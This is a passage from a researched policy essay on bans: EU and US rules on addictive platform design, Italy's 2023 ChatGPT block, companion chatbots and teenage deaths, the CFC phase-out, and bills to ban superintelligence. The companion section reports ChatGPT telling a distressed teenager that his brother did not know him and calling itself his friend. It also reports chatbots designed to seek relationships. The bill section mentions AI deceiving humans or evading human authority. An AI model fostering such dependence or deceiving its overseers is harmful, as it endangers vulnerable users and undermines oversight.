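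The proposal does address the main weakness of the Belgian ban. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the Commission can enforce consumer rules itself only if they apply directly in every EU country. The new act would apply directly, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6 per cent of their worldwide sales for widespread breaches. A game company that ignored one small country's regulator might take a fine of that size more seriously.

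Critics disagree about how much the proposals should leave to users. In *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the Digital Fairness Act still expects people to protect themselves. An off switch helps only those who find and use it. She also cites the Commission's estimate that the act would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer harm a year, about €30 per person in the EU. The figure includes subscriptions and other sales practices, so it gives little idea of what the rules on addictive features would achieve.

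European Digital Rights objects to the KIDS Act for a different reason. Its adviser Simeon de Brouwer says that adults would also have to prove their age when they open accounts (quoted in Smalley, 2026, *European Commission set to push social media restrictions, safety requirements into law*). A design rule that applies only to children needs age checks, just as an age limit does. A rule that applies to everyone would avoid age checks, but would take the restricted feature away from adults who like it.

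### Britain, New York and California

Britain has regulated the design of online services for children since 2020. Under its Children's Code, which the privacy regulator enforces, services should set strong privacy protections by default and should not nudge children into weakening them. As the 2021 compliance deadline approached, YouTube turned off autoplay by default for under-18s, and TikTok stopped sending teenagers notifications late in the evening. The code probably contributed to these changes, although the companies were also under pressure in the United States. Disputes over platform design continued, as the European cases show.

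A second set of codes under the Online Safety Act came into force in July 2025. Ofcom, the communications regulator, requires services to keep content about suicide, self-harm and eating disorders out of children's feeds. It has since worked on further measures, which it sets out in *Online Safety* (2025).

In July 2026 the UK government announced tighter limits for 16- and 17-year-olds, who are too old for its planned ban on social media for under-16s. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), social media services will have to block them from midnight to 6 a.m. and turn off autoplay and continuous personalised feeds, all by default. Stanciuc's *UK social media curfew proposed for older teens* (2026) gives spring 2027 as the starting date. The curfew covers the same hours as South Korea's, but teenagers can switch it off, so its effect will depend partly on how many do.

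New York and California concentrate on the feed. New York's SAFE for Kids Act of 2024 bars platforms from showing under-18s a feed based on their past behaviour, or sending them notifications about such feeds overnight, without a parent's consent. Platforms can still show posts from accounts a child follows, for example in chronological order. The act takes effect 180 days after the state's attorney general finalises the rules she proposed in September 2025.

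California passed a similar law in 2024, and NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, sued to stop it on free speech grounds. A federal judge blocked the limits on notifications. In September 2025 an appeals court also blocked a rule on hiding the number of likes but refused to block the restriction on feeds. Until January 2027 that restriction applies only to users whom platforms know to be minors. After that, platforms must make a reasonable effort to work out who is a child.

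### Experiments on time and feeds

In a randomised trial in 2018, a team led by the economist Hunt Allcott paid American Facebook users to leave the site for four weeks. The users who left gained about an hour a day, and their wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th to about the 54th percentile. They also used Facebook less after the experiment ended.

A much larger trial, which a team including Allcott published in 2025, covered about 35,000 users of Facebook and Instagram before the 2020 American election. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved an index of happiness, anxiety and depression by 0.06 standard deviations, and leaving Instagram improved it by 0.04. The gain from leaving Instagram was largest among women under 25.

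Smaller trials tend to find larger effects. In one from 2025, 467 people agreed to block the internet on their phones for two weeks while keeping calls and texts. Their wellbeing and mental health improved by about half a standard deviation, although only about a quarter kept the block on for most of the period. The volunteers wanted to use their phones less and knew which treatment they were getting, so some of the gain may come from their expectations. Reviews of trials published in 2025 also disagree, with one finding an average gain of about 0.17 standard deviations from cutting down and another finding no reliable benefit from giving up social media completely.

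A Canadian trial came closest to testing the EU's one-hour limit. Distressed students aged 17 to 25 were asked to limit social media to an hour a day for three weeks. They averaged 78 minutes a day, compared with 188 in the control group, and reported less anxiety and depression and more sleep. A 13-year-old who is not distressed and has not volunteered may react differently. Few trials include children under 16, the group that most of the new laws are meant to protect.

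Fewer experiments have changed the design of an app. For three months in 2020, academics working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a feed in chronological order, which is roughly what New York and California would give children. These users spent about a fifth less time on Facebook and a tenth less on Instagram than people with the usual feed. But some moved to other apps, and those on Facebook saw more posts from untrustworthy sources. The study measured political attitudes, which barely changed, so it does not show whether the new feed made anyone happier.

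Tools that people choose for themselves can also work. Allcott and two colleagues gave about 2,000 American adults an app that let them set limits for the next day and made the limits hard to override. Use of the most tempting apps fell by 16 per cent over twelve weeks. This suggests that the off switch in the Digital Fairness Act could help adults who want to cut down, if they cannot undo their choice with one tap. TikTok's reminder did much less, probably because teenagers had not asked for it and could carry on.

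The table sets the main design rules beside the evidence for each.

| Rule | Best evidence | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| Feed in order of time | Large randomised trial: 10 to 20 per cent less time | Good for adults' time, none on their wellbeing |
| Hard daily limit | Small trial of distressed students: less anxiety and depression | Promising, but only for volunteers |
| Limit that users can dismiss | TikTok's own test: 1.5 minutes less a day | Good evidence that it does little |
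| Autoplay off | Small trial with Netflix viewers: less watching | Weak for social media |
| Night-time cut-off | South Korea: about 1.5 minutes more sleep | Suggests a small effect, at least with many gaps |
| No notifications at night | A short trial of turning off all notifications found no less phone use | Mostly plausibility, since sleep may still improve |
| No endless scroll | No large trial on children's feeds | Plausibility |

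Platforms could fill many of these gaps. They constantly test small changes to their apps on randomly chosen users, so a company could turn off endless scroll for some teenagers and compare their sleep, mood and time on the app with those of others. The Commission already used Meta's internal data in its case, and regulators could require companies to run such tests and publish the results. The tests would also need to track use of other apps, because a teenager who leaves Instagram for YouTube may not sleep any longer.

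## Chatbots: from Italy's block of ChatGPT to rules for AI companions

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within five months, New York City's schools and Italy's data protection regulator had both blocked it, and by the end of May 2023 both had changed course. The debate has since moved to companion chatbots, which people use for ongoing personal or emotional conversations. Lawmakers are deciding whether to ban them for children or regulate how they behave.

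### Italy's four-week block

On 20 March 2023 a data breach at OpenAI exposed some ChatGPT users' conversations and subscribers' payment details. Ten days later the Italian regulator, the Garante, issued an urgent order temporarily barring OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. *Stop to ChatGPT by the Italian SA*, Otto Schmidt's reprint of the regulator's statement, gives the main reasons: OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data, it seemed to have no legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about real people. The regulator also complained that OpenAI did not check users' ages, according to ThePrint.

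A chatbot cannot answer Italians without processing their data, so the order amounted to a ban. OpenAI controlled all access to ChatGPT and closed it to Italian users itself. The regulator therefore did not need help from internet providers, unlike Nepal's government in 2025.

On 11 April the regulator offered to suspend the order if OpenAI met a list of conditions by the end of the month. Its statement *ChatGPT* (2023) required OpenAI to explain how it used data, choose a proper legal basis for training on it, and let people correct, erase or object to the use of information about themselves. OpenAI also had to ask new users to declare that they were adults. By the end of September it needed a stronger system to keep out children under 13 and older children whose parents had not agreed.

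ChatGPT returned on 28 April. Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* lists the changes OpenAI said it had made, including a fuller privacy policy that people could read before signing up, a way to have inaccurate information erased, and a form that let Europeans keep their chats out of training. Some of the new information also went to users outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

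These were gains for privacy, but some were weak in practice. The first age check relied on whatever age a user typed in. ThePrint reports that people who objected to OpenAI's use of their data had to supply detailed personal information, including prompts that showed ChatGPT had used it.

In November 2024 the Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million. It concluded that the company had not shown a legal basis for training its models, had no system for checking ages and had not run a public information campaign that the regulator had ordered in 2023. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the fine in March 2026. Under EU law, one national regulator takes the lead on a company with a base in the EU. Ireland's regulator took that role for OpenAI in February 2024, while the Italian case was under way, and the court held that Italy should have handed the case over. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court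 of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority’s Order* (2026) notes that the court did not examine the alleged breaches. The judgment therefore left open whether OpenAI had trained ChatGPT lawfully, which was the Italian regulator's most serious concern in 2023.

### What the block did to programmers

The block came without warning and covered one country, so economists could compare Italians with their neighbours. They studied programmers because GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, records the time of every change.

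The best-known result comes from a draft that Kreitmeir and Raschky have since replaced, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023). It compared about 8,000 GitHub users in Italy, Austria and France. Italians who belonged to a company or other organisation were about half as likely to publish a new version of their software in the first two working days of the block, and then recovered. Unaffiliated users showed no such dip, and the other measures of output showed no clear change in either group.

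The later version, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), covers more than 36,000 users, adds Spain to the comparison and uses broader measures of output. Overall, the block had no significant effect on the quantity or quality of Italian users' output. The main loss was in closing "issues", which are reports of bugs and other tasks. About 1.4 per cent of users closed one on a given day, and the block cut that share by roughly a third.

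More surprisingly, less experienced programmers were about 10 per cent more likely to record some work in the first two working days without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their code. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had given beginners faulty code that took a long time to fix, or had distracted them. They counted anyone who had joined GitHub since 2017 as less experienced, which is a rough guide to skill.

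*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the same block, estimates that Italian programmers' productivity fell by 8.7 per cent at first. The studies disagree partly because they measure different kinds of work over a few days. The 2024 paper compares only four working days before Easter with four the week before. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, kept working in Italy throughout the block. ChatGPT was much worse at programming in 2023 than current models are, so none of these results is a good guide to the effect a block would have today.

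All the studies found signs that people got round the block. The 2023 draft found that Google searches about VPNs rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale on the first working day, and that the increase faded over the next three. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by about 9 per cent over the week. *Beyond Code* found that VPN searches went back to normal once ChatGPT returned.

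This evasion makes the effect of losing ChatGPT look smaller than it was. For example, if a third of Italian programmers had kept using ChatGPT through a VPN, a measured loss of 8.7 per cent would imply a loss of about 13 per cent among those who stopped. But searches for VPNs show interest rather than successful use, and many employers forbid VPNs on work computers.

### School bans

In January 2023 New York City's education department, which runs the largest school system in the United States, blocked ChatGPT on school devices and networks. Officials worried that it would harm learning and give pupils unsafe or inaccurate answers. Los Angeles and Seattle had similar blocks. In May the New York schools chancellor, David Banks, reversed the policy. He wrote that fear had led officials to overlook how the technology could help, and that pupils would need to understand it.

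The New York ban could do little to stop pupils using ChatGPT for homework, since they could use it on their own phones or at home. Richer pupils were more likely to have their own device. The ban may have kept ChatGPT out of some lessons, but the city published no evaluation of learning or cheating that would show whether it helped.

Surveys of American high schools by Stanford researchers suggest that fears of a wave of cheating were exaggerated. Before ChatGPT appeared, between 60 and 70 per cent of pupils admitted to cheating in the past month, and about the same share did so in 2023. These figures are the share of pupils who cheated at all, so they could hide a rise in how often or how thoroughly pupils cheated.

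### Use after 2023

Chatbot use grew after the bans. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in November 2023. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, and a month later Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Surveys by the Pew Research Center found that 13 per cent of American teenagers had used ChatGPT for schoolwork in 2023 and 26 per cent in 2024. By late 2025 nearly two-thirds of American teenagers used chatbots.

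This growth is weak evidence that bans on chatbots must fail. Italy's ban lasted four weeks, New York's covered only school equipment, and neither was meant to end chatbot use permanently. Italy's regulator let ChatGPT back after getting most of what it had asked for.

### Companion chatbots and the deaths of teenagers

Some companion chatbots are separate products. Replika offers each user a single artificial friend, and Character.AI lets people talk to thousands of invented or borrowed personalities. Many people also confide in general assistants such as ChatGPT, so companion chatbots are hard to define in law.

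Companions quickly became popular with young people. In a 2025 survey of about a thousand American teenagers by the charity Common Sense Media, 72 per cent had tried one and more than half used them several times a month. About one in ten preferred talking to a companion over talking to friends. Issues in Science and Technology (2025) reports that 31 per cent found companions more enjoyable, but that figure includes teenagers who found the two equally satisfying.

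Several families blame chatbots for a child's death. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after what *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes as a sexual and romantic relationship with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother sued Character.AI that October. The parents of Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado who died in 2023, sued later. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, which had licensed its technology, agreed to settle these and other cases, so no jury decided whether the chatbots had contributed to the deaths.

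Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI. He had told ChatGPT that he was close only to it and to his brother. In its reply, ChatGPT suggested that his brother did not really know him and described itself as "still here, still listening, still your friend". Law professor Gaia Bernstein read out the exchange at a Brookings Institution event, transcribed in *AI Companion Bots as a Public Health Issue* (2026). OpenAI denied responsibility and said ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than a hundred times.

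The transcripts are strong evidence that chatbots sometimes respond terribly to a child in danger, but they cannot show whether AI companions have raised the number of suicides. Well over a thousand Americans under 18 die by suicide in a typical year, and if most teenagers now use chatbots, many of those who die will have used one whether or not it made any difference.

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15 per cent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which came to more than a million people a week. Most of them probably did not get the idea of suicide from ChatGPT, but its replies could make their situation better or worse.

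### Character.AI excludes minors and goes bankrupt

In October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18. It limited them to two hours a day at first and removed the feature by 25 November, though they could still use other features, such as making stories. It also began to estimate users' ages. No outside researcher has published a count of minors who kept chatting on accounts with a false age. The state attorneys general say the company's records include more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors, though many may be dormant.

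Character.ai filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), it blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" and said it would close the platform if it could not find a suitable buyer. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports from the court filings that the business would have been unsustainable even without its legal costs.

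Investors valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023. In December 2026 a company called Smirks and Pangs won the platform at auction with a bid of just over $32 million, and Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to some of its technology and certain legal claims. The bankruptcy court, which had to approve the sale, scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December.

Before the auction, 42 attorneys general had tried to block the sale because the chat histories included children's most private conversations. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company replied that the buyer would keep running the service and would receive adults' chats, but no accounts or data belonging to under-18s. Bankruptcy poses a privacy risk that it did not for gin distilleries, because a failed companion company leaves a record of what millions of people told it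 in confidence, and its creditors have an interest in selling that record.

### A ban for minors or rules for everyone

American lawmakers have two main models for regulating AI companions. The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban them for anyone under 18. Speakers at Brookings said in May 2026 that the bill was still before Congress. California's SB 243, which is already law, lets minors use companions but sets rules for the companies.

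| | GUARD Act, as introduced | California's SB 243 |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use companions | Adults only | Anyone |
| Age checks | Every chatbot user must prove their age | None, but extra duties to users the company knows are minors |
| Suicide and self-harm | Crime to offer a chatbot that encourages them | Companies must publish and follow a protocol, including referral to crisis services |
| Telling users it is an AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | When users might think it is human; minors always |
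| Breaks | No rule needed for minors | Reminder to minors at least every three hours |
| Penalty | Fines of up to $100,000 | Users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation |
| Status | Before Congress in May 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 |

California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, on the same day in October 2025 that he signed SB 243. AB 1064 would have barred companies from offering minors a companion chatbot that could foreseeably encourage self-harm, among other things. Newsom argued that no company could be sure of meeting that standard, so the bill might cut minors off from chatbots altogether. If it had, it would have been a near-prohibition, like the £50 gin licence of 1736.

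Other states have passed narrower rules. New York requires AI companions to respond to signs of suicidal thinking and to remind users regularly that they are talking to a machine. Illinois bans only one use of chatbots, prohibiting companies from offering AI therapy without a licensed professional.

SB 243's weakest provision is probably the break reminder. TikTok's prompt after an hour barely reduced teenagers' use, and a prompt every three hours will reach far fewer people. The self-harm protocol matters more, but companies will need to test it in long conversations. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation goes on, which is when a distressed user may need them most. The extra duties to minors apply only when a company knows a user is a minor, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages.

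The GUARD Act avoids that last problem by requiring everyone to prove their age, including adults who only want help with a spreadsheet. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026) that forcing chatbots to collect personal information is a backwards way to protect children. It prefers parental controls and a "child flag", a setting on a child's device that signals to services that they should treat the user as a child. This would spare adults an identity check, but it protects only children whose parents set it up.

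ITIF had already opposed bans in *Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), noting that many young people use companions to practise social skills or get emotional support at any hour. This is a serious objection if companions do help lonely teenagers. Researchers have begun to test whether they do in trials, but so far mainly with adults.

### What trials show about loneliness and dependence

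In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the largest trial of ChatGPT. They asked 981 adults to use it for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive one, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal matters or whatever they liked.

On average, people were slightly less lonely by the end of the study but spent less time with others. The type of voice and conversation made only small differences. Personal conversations were associated with slightly more loneliness than open-ended ones, but with less emotional dependence on the chatbot. People who used ChatGPT most were lonelier and more dependent on it, and they socialised less.

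Participants chose how long to use ChatGPT, and lonely people may choose to use it more, so that last result does not prove that heavy use is harmful. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the average fall in loneliness could have happened anyway.

Two smaller trials had such a group. Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano, at Princeton, asked 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either talking to Replika or playing word games. They found no significant difference between the two groups' social lives or relationships. In a Canadian trial, about 300 first-term university students spent two weeks texting a randomly chosen fellow student, texting a supportive chatbot or writing a short journal. Texting another student reduced loneliness, while the chatbot did no better than the journal.

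A team led by Hannah Rose Kirk, with researchers from Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute, ran trials with 3,532 people in which they varied how strongly a chatbot behaved as if it wanted a relationship. People found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing, and some grew attached to them. A month of emotional conversations brought no clear improvement in mental or social health. If this holds up, a company that designs a companion to be as popular as possible will tend to make users more attached to it without making it more helpful.

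AI companions do seem to comfort people briefly. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas at Harvard, talking to one reduced loneliness, measured immediately afterwards, about as much as talking to another person and more than watching videos. These findings can all be true, since someone can feel better after every conversation and be no less lonely a month later.

The trials give little support to the claim that companions cure loneliness, but they do not show that modest use harms the average adult. They are too small to detect rare outcomes such as suicide, which would require hundreds of thousands of participants. Most participants used a chatbot for minutes a day at the researchers' request, while the teenagers in the lawsuits chose to use one for hours. A trial that asked willing teenagers who already use companions heavily to stop for a month would better inform the laws now under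 debate, and would be easier to justify ethically than one that gave companions to children.

### Treating companions like an unsafe drug

Bernstein wants the government to regulate companions as a public health problem. At the Brookings event she described three layers of harm: missing safeguards, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide; addictive features, such as constant flattery and invented memories; and the loss of human relationships. She worries most about children who never learn to handle embarrassment or disagreement because a chatbot is always available and always agrees. She argued that most of the bills before legislators deal with the first layer and neglect the third.

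In *From Bans to Recalls*, Bernstein (2026) proposes that officials eventually approve AI companions before they go on sale and monitor them afterwards, as they do with medicines. Until then she favours bans for minors. She argues that these bans are really recalls, because they remove particular products that are unsafe for children, and a company can bring its product back once it is safe.

Her best argument is that a company that makes its chatbot less absorbing will lose users to its rivals, so moving first is too risky for any company, and a rule for all of them would remove that risk. Character.AI's history partly fits, since it barred minors from open-ended chat and was bankrupt within a year. But its finances were so poor that it might well have failed anyway.

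Italy's block of ChatGPT worked much like a product recall. The regulator stopped the service, listed what was wrong and let it return after four weeks. It could do so because its conditions were specific, such as posting a notice on a web page or providing a form for objections. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an AI companion damages a child's friendships, and measuring that could take years, so a recall of companions for minors would in practice be a ban with no clear end.

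Bernstein also cites the claim that loneliness is as bad for health as smoking 15 cigarettes a day. That comparison comes from studies of social ties and death rates, not of chatbots. It supports her case only if AI companions make people lonelier over time, which the trials have not yet shown.

### Amnesty's call for prohibition

In 2026 Amnesty International went much further by calling on governments to prohibit "standalone generative AI systems, based on unlawful web scraping". The essay *GenAI* (Taggart Tech, 2026) quotes the demand and describes it as based mainly on privacy and the rule of law. Developers of large language models get much of their training data by scraping, the automated copying of web pages in bulk.

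Amnesty objects to how companies make the product, so its proposed ban would presumably allow a system trained only on lawfully obtained data. The ban would remove today's leading chatbots if nearly all scraping is unlawful, but it might cover very little if companies can justify scraping as a "legitimate interest" under EU law. In 2023 the Italian regulator told OpenAI to rely on either that justification or users' consent, and the court that annulled OpenAI's fine did not rule on whether legitimate interest applied. European data regulators said jointly in December 2024 that legitimate interest can sometimes justify training a model.

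Taggart Tech sets out the usual objections to such a ban: it would create a black market, officials could not enforce it without intrusive surveillance, and a country acting alone would fall behind. Suicides fell sharply after the Sri Lankan government banned the most lethal pesticides, so one version of the first objection, that nobody can name a ban that stopped a behaviour, is too strong. The essay concludes that governments should regulate generative AI, while individuals and organisations remain free to reject it. Several software projects have rejected it, including the programming language Zig, which bars all AI-generated contributions.

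### Where displaced users go

The most common objection to banning AI companions for minors is that teenagers will move to something worse, such as a foreign app with no safeguards or an open-weight model. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models, remove their restrictions and ignore later rules, and nobody can recall copies already downloaded.

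Whether this defeats a ban depends on what share of users move to another service and how much more harmful that service is. Suppose companions do 1 unit of harm to each teenage user and a ban sends some of those users to a service that does 3 units. The ban does more harm than good if more than a third of them move. If the new service is only one and a half times as harmful, more than two-thirds would have to move.

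Evidence about real displaced users is thin, and most of it comes from other products:

- **ChatGPT in Italy.** People looked for VPNs, which would have taken them back to the same chatbot rather than a worse one. Three days was enough for most of the extra searching to fade, perhaps because those who wanted a VPN had found one.
- **Adult websites in the United States.** The shift in searches towards a site that ignored the age-check laws is still the best evidence for the objection, although it may mostly reflect adults.
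- **Social media in Australia.** eSafety found no significant change in chatbot use, but most children had kept their social media.
- **Character.AI.** Nobody has published a study of where its under-18 users went after November 2025. This would be the most relevant evidence of all, and the company's records or a survey of former users could provide some of it.

Many of Character.AI's teenagers probably moved to general assistants, because they already used them for schoolwork, so a ban on companions alone could shift emotional conversations to products it does not cover. That could be an improvement if the general assistants handle crises better, but Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, so this is not a safe assumption.

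Open-weight models limit what any ban can do, as Italy found with a second block. In January 2025 its regulator ordered the Chinese company DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, and the app disappeared from Italian app stores. DeepSeek had already published the parameters of its main model, and other companies were soon offering it on their own servers. This did not matter much for privacy, since someone who runs a model at home sends no data. But a teenager in distress who did the same would be using a chatbot with no crisis protocol and no company responsible for it.

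Running a model at home still takes some skill, patience and a good computer, which will put off many 13-year-olds. They are more likely to turn to a small website that runs an open-weight model for its users and advertises the lack of restrictions. Such sites need payment processors, web hosts and often app stores, all of which governments can pressure. But a site that earns little and operates abroad has less to lose than Character.AI did, and American families would find it much harder to sue.

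## Bans on production: ozone-destroying chemicals and proposals to ban superintelligence

A teenager who loses one chatbot can often find another, because many companies offer them. If only a few firms can make a product, a government may do better to stop its production. Parliament did this in 1757, when it barred a small number of large distillers from using grain. The most successful modern example is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty that ended almost all production of ozone-destroying chemicals.

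Some lawmakers now want a similar ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that would surpass people at nearly all mental work, but no country has tried such a ban.

### How the world phased out CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are gases that manufacturers used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They do not burn and are barely toxic, so they were safer in a kitchen than the gases they replaced. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, where sunlight would break them apart and release chlorine. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects people from the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer.

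In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third. Two years later 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it required them only to halve their use of CFCs, but governments tightened the deadlines as the evidence grew and replacements became available.

| Agreement | Richer countries | Poorer countries |
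|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze CFCs in 1989, halve them by 1998 | The same steps ten years later |
| London, 1990 | End CFCs by 2000 | End CFCs by 2010 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs by 1996 | End CFCs by 2010 |

Several features made the treaty easier to obey than most bans. A few chemical companies made most of the world's CFCs, and one American firm, DuPont, made about a quarter. These companies could also make the replacements. DuPont had opposed regulation for years, but in 1988 it announced that it would stop making CFCs, and it went on to sell substitutes. Customers wanted refrigeration and air conditioning, and did not care which gas made them work.

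The first replacements, HCFCs, still damaged ozone, though far less, and governments later set deadlines for ending them too. The next ones, HFCs, do not damage ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 countries agreed to cut those as well. The treaty also allowed exemptions where no good replacement existed, including for asthma inhalers.

Poorer countries got extra time, and from 1991 a fund also paid the additional cost of switching their factories to other chemicals. The fund has since approved more than $4 billion. China and India joined the treaty only after richer countries had agreed to set up the fund.

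Members of the treaty could not buy CFCs from countries outside it, and later could not buy refrigerators and other goods containing CFCs from them either. A country that wanted to export refrigerators therefore had a strong reason to join. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

The world made about a million tonnes of CFCs in 1986 and almost none by 2010. Production of all ozone-destroying chemicals has fallen by about 98 per cent since 1990. The ozone layer is recovering slowly because CFCs stay in the air for decades. Scientists expect it to return to its 1980 state around 2040 over most of the world and around 2066 over Antarctica.

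Some of the early cuts might have happened without the treaty. The United States had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and in 1997 the economists James Murdoch and Todd Sandler argued that the first reductions were roughly what countries would have made out of self-interest. This argument applies much less to the later phase-out in poorer countries, which depended on the treaty's fund.

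### Smuggling and the CFC-11 mystery

When richer countries stopped production in 1996, millions of cars still had air conditioners that ran on CFC-12. The United States had also taxed the gas heavily since 1990, which made smuggling more profitable. Russia was still making CFCs in breach of the treaty, while China and India could lawfully make them for several more years. Smugglers labelled new gas as recycled, which was legal to import, or claimed that a shipment was only passing through to another country.

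Estimates of the illegal CFC trade in the mid-1990s centre on roughly 20,000 tonnes a year. This was a serious crime problem, but it equalled only about 2 per cent of world production in 1986. American prosecutors pursued the smugglers, and in 1997 governments agreed to license all imports and exports. Donor countries paid Russia to close its CFC factories, which it did by the end of 2000. Demand also shrank as drivers scrapped old cars that used CFCs, whereas illegal gin sellers in the 1730s could expect new customers every year.

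The second failure came to light in 2018, when scientists led by Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, once a common gas for making foam, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or about a quarter, after 2012. Old refrigerators and foam leak CFC-11 for decades, but those leaks should have been getting smaller. The most likely explanation was that someone had started making the gas again.

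Researchers combined air samples from stations in South Korea and Japan with wind records and traced 40 to 60 per cent of the rise to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The source of the rest remains uncertain. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, found 18 Chinese companies that admitted using CFC-11 to make foam because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternative. The Chinese government inspected factories and prosecuted offenders. Between 2018 and 2019 worldwide emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes, back to roughly their level before the rise.

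Scientists detected this breach from hundreds of kilometres away, without needing access to any factory. Few bans can be checked so reliably, and the gin acts and American Prohibition had no comparable check.

### The call for a prohibition on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence could be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supported building it. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, were among the first to sign.

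The statement did not say which systems a law should cover, who would enforce it or how anyone would measure agreement. These omissions made it easier for people with very different politics to sign, but left the difficult decisions to lawmakers.

In an earlier appeal, in 2023, more than 1,000 researchers and business leaders asked AI companies to stop training the most powerful models for at least six months, but no leading company publicly did so. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress passed a safety law. The draft published by Sanders's Senate office (2026) cites both appeals. A building ban would be easy to check because large construction sites are hard to hide, but it would also stop data centres that run harmless services.

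### The Sanders and Casar bill

In September 2026 Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban systems that beat human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and systems able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, used a broader definition that included systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks.

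The bill would also ban any system with at least one "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any of six listed traits that could lead to superintelligence. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans and to modify its own functions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) adds the ability to hack into computers by getting round restrictions and to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or use a system with any of these traits, even inside a company.

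The third part is a temporary pause on systems trained with 10^25 or more computer operations. The EU's AI Act uses the same threshold to identify models that may pose wider risks. The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would submit plans before starting work and get approval before releasing a system to the public.

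People who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. Companies would risk the "corporate death penalty", as Bernie Sanders's Senate office calls it in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The phrase usually means forced dissolution. The department would monitor the most advanced models throughout their life cycle, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. The government would also have to seek international agreements to ban superintelligence.

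Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reported that some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Cappelletti thought it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. Democrats take over both houses in January 2027, when the sponsors will have to reintroduce the bill, but President Donald Trump could still veto it.

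A British bill also has poor prospects, because bills from individual members of parliament rarely become law without government support. Alex Sobel, a Labour member, introduced it on behalf of the campaign group ControlAI. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* reports that it would cover systems that could seriously damage British security by overriding or evading human authorities.

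### A narrower ban on AI that builds better AI

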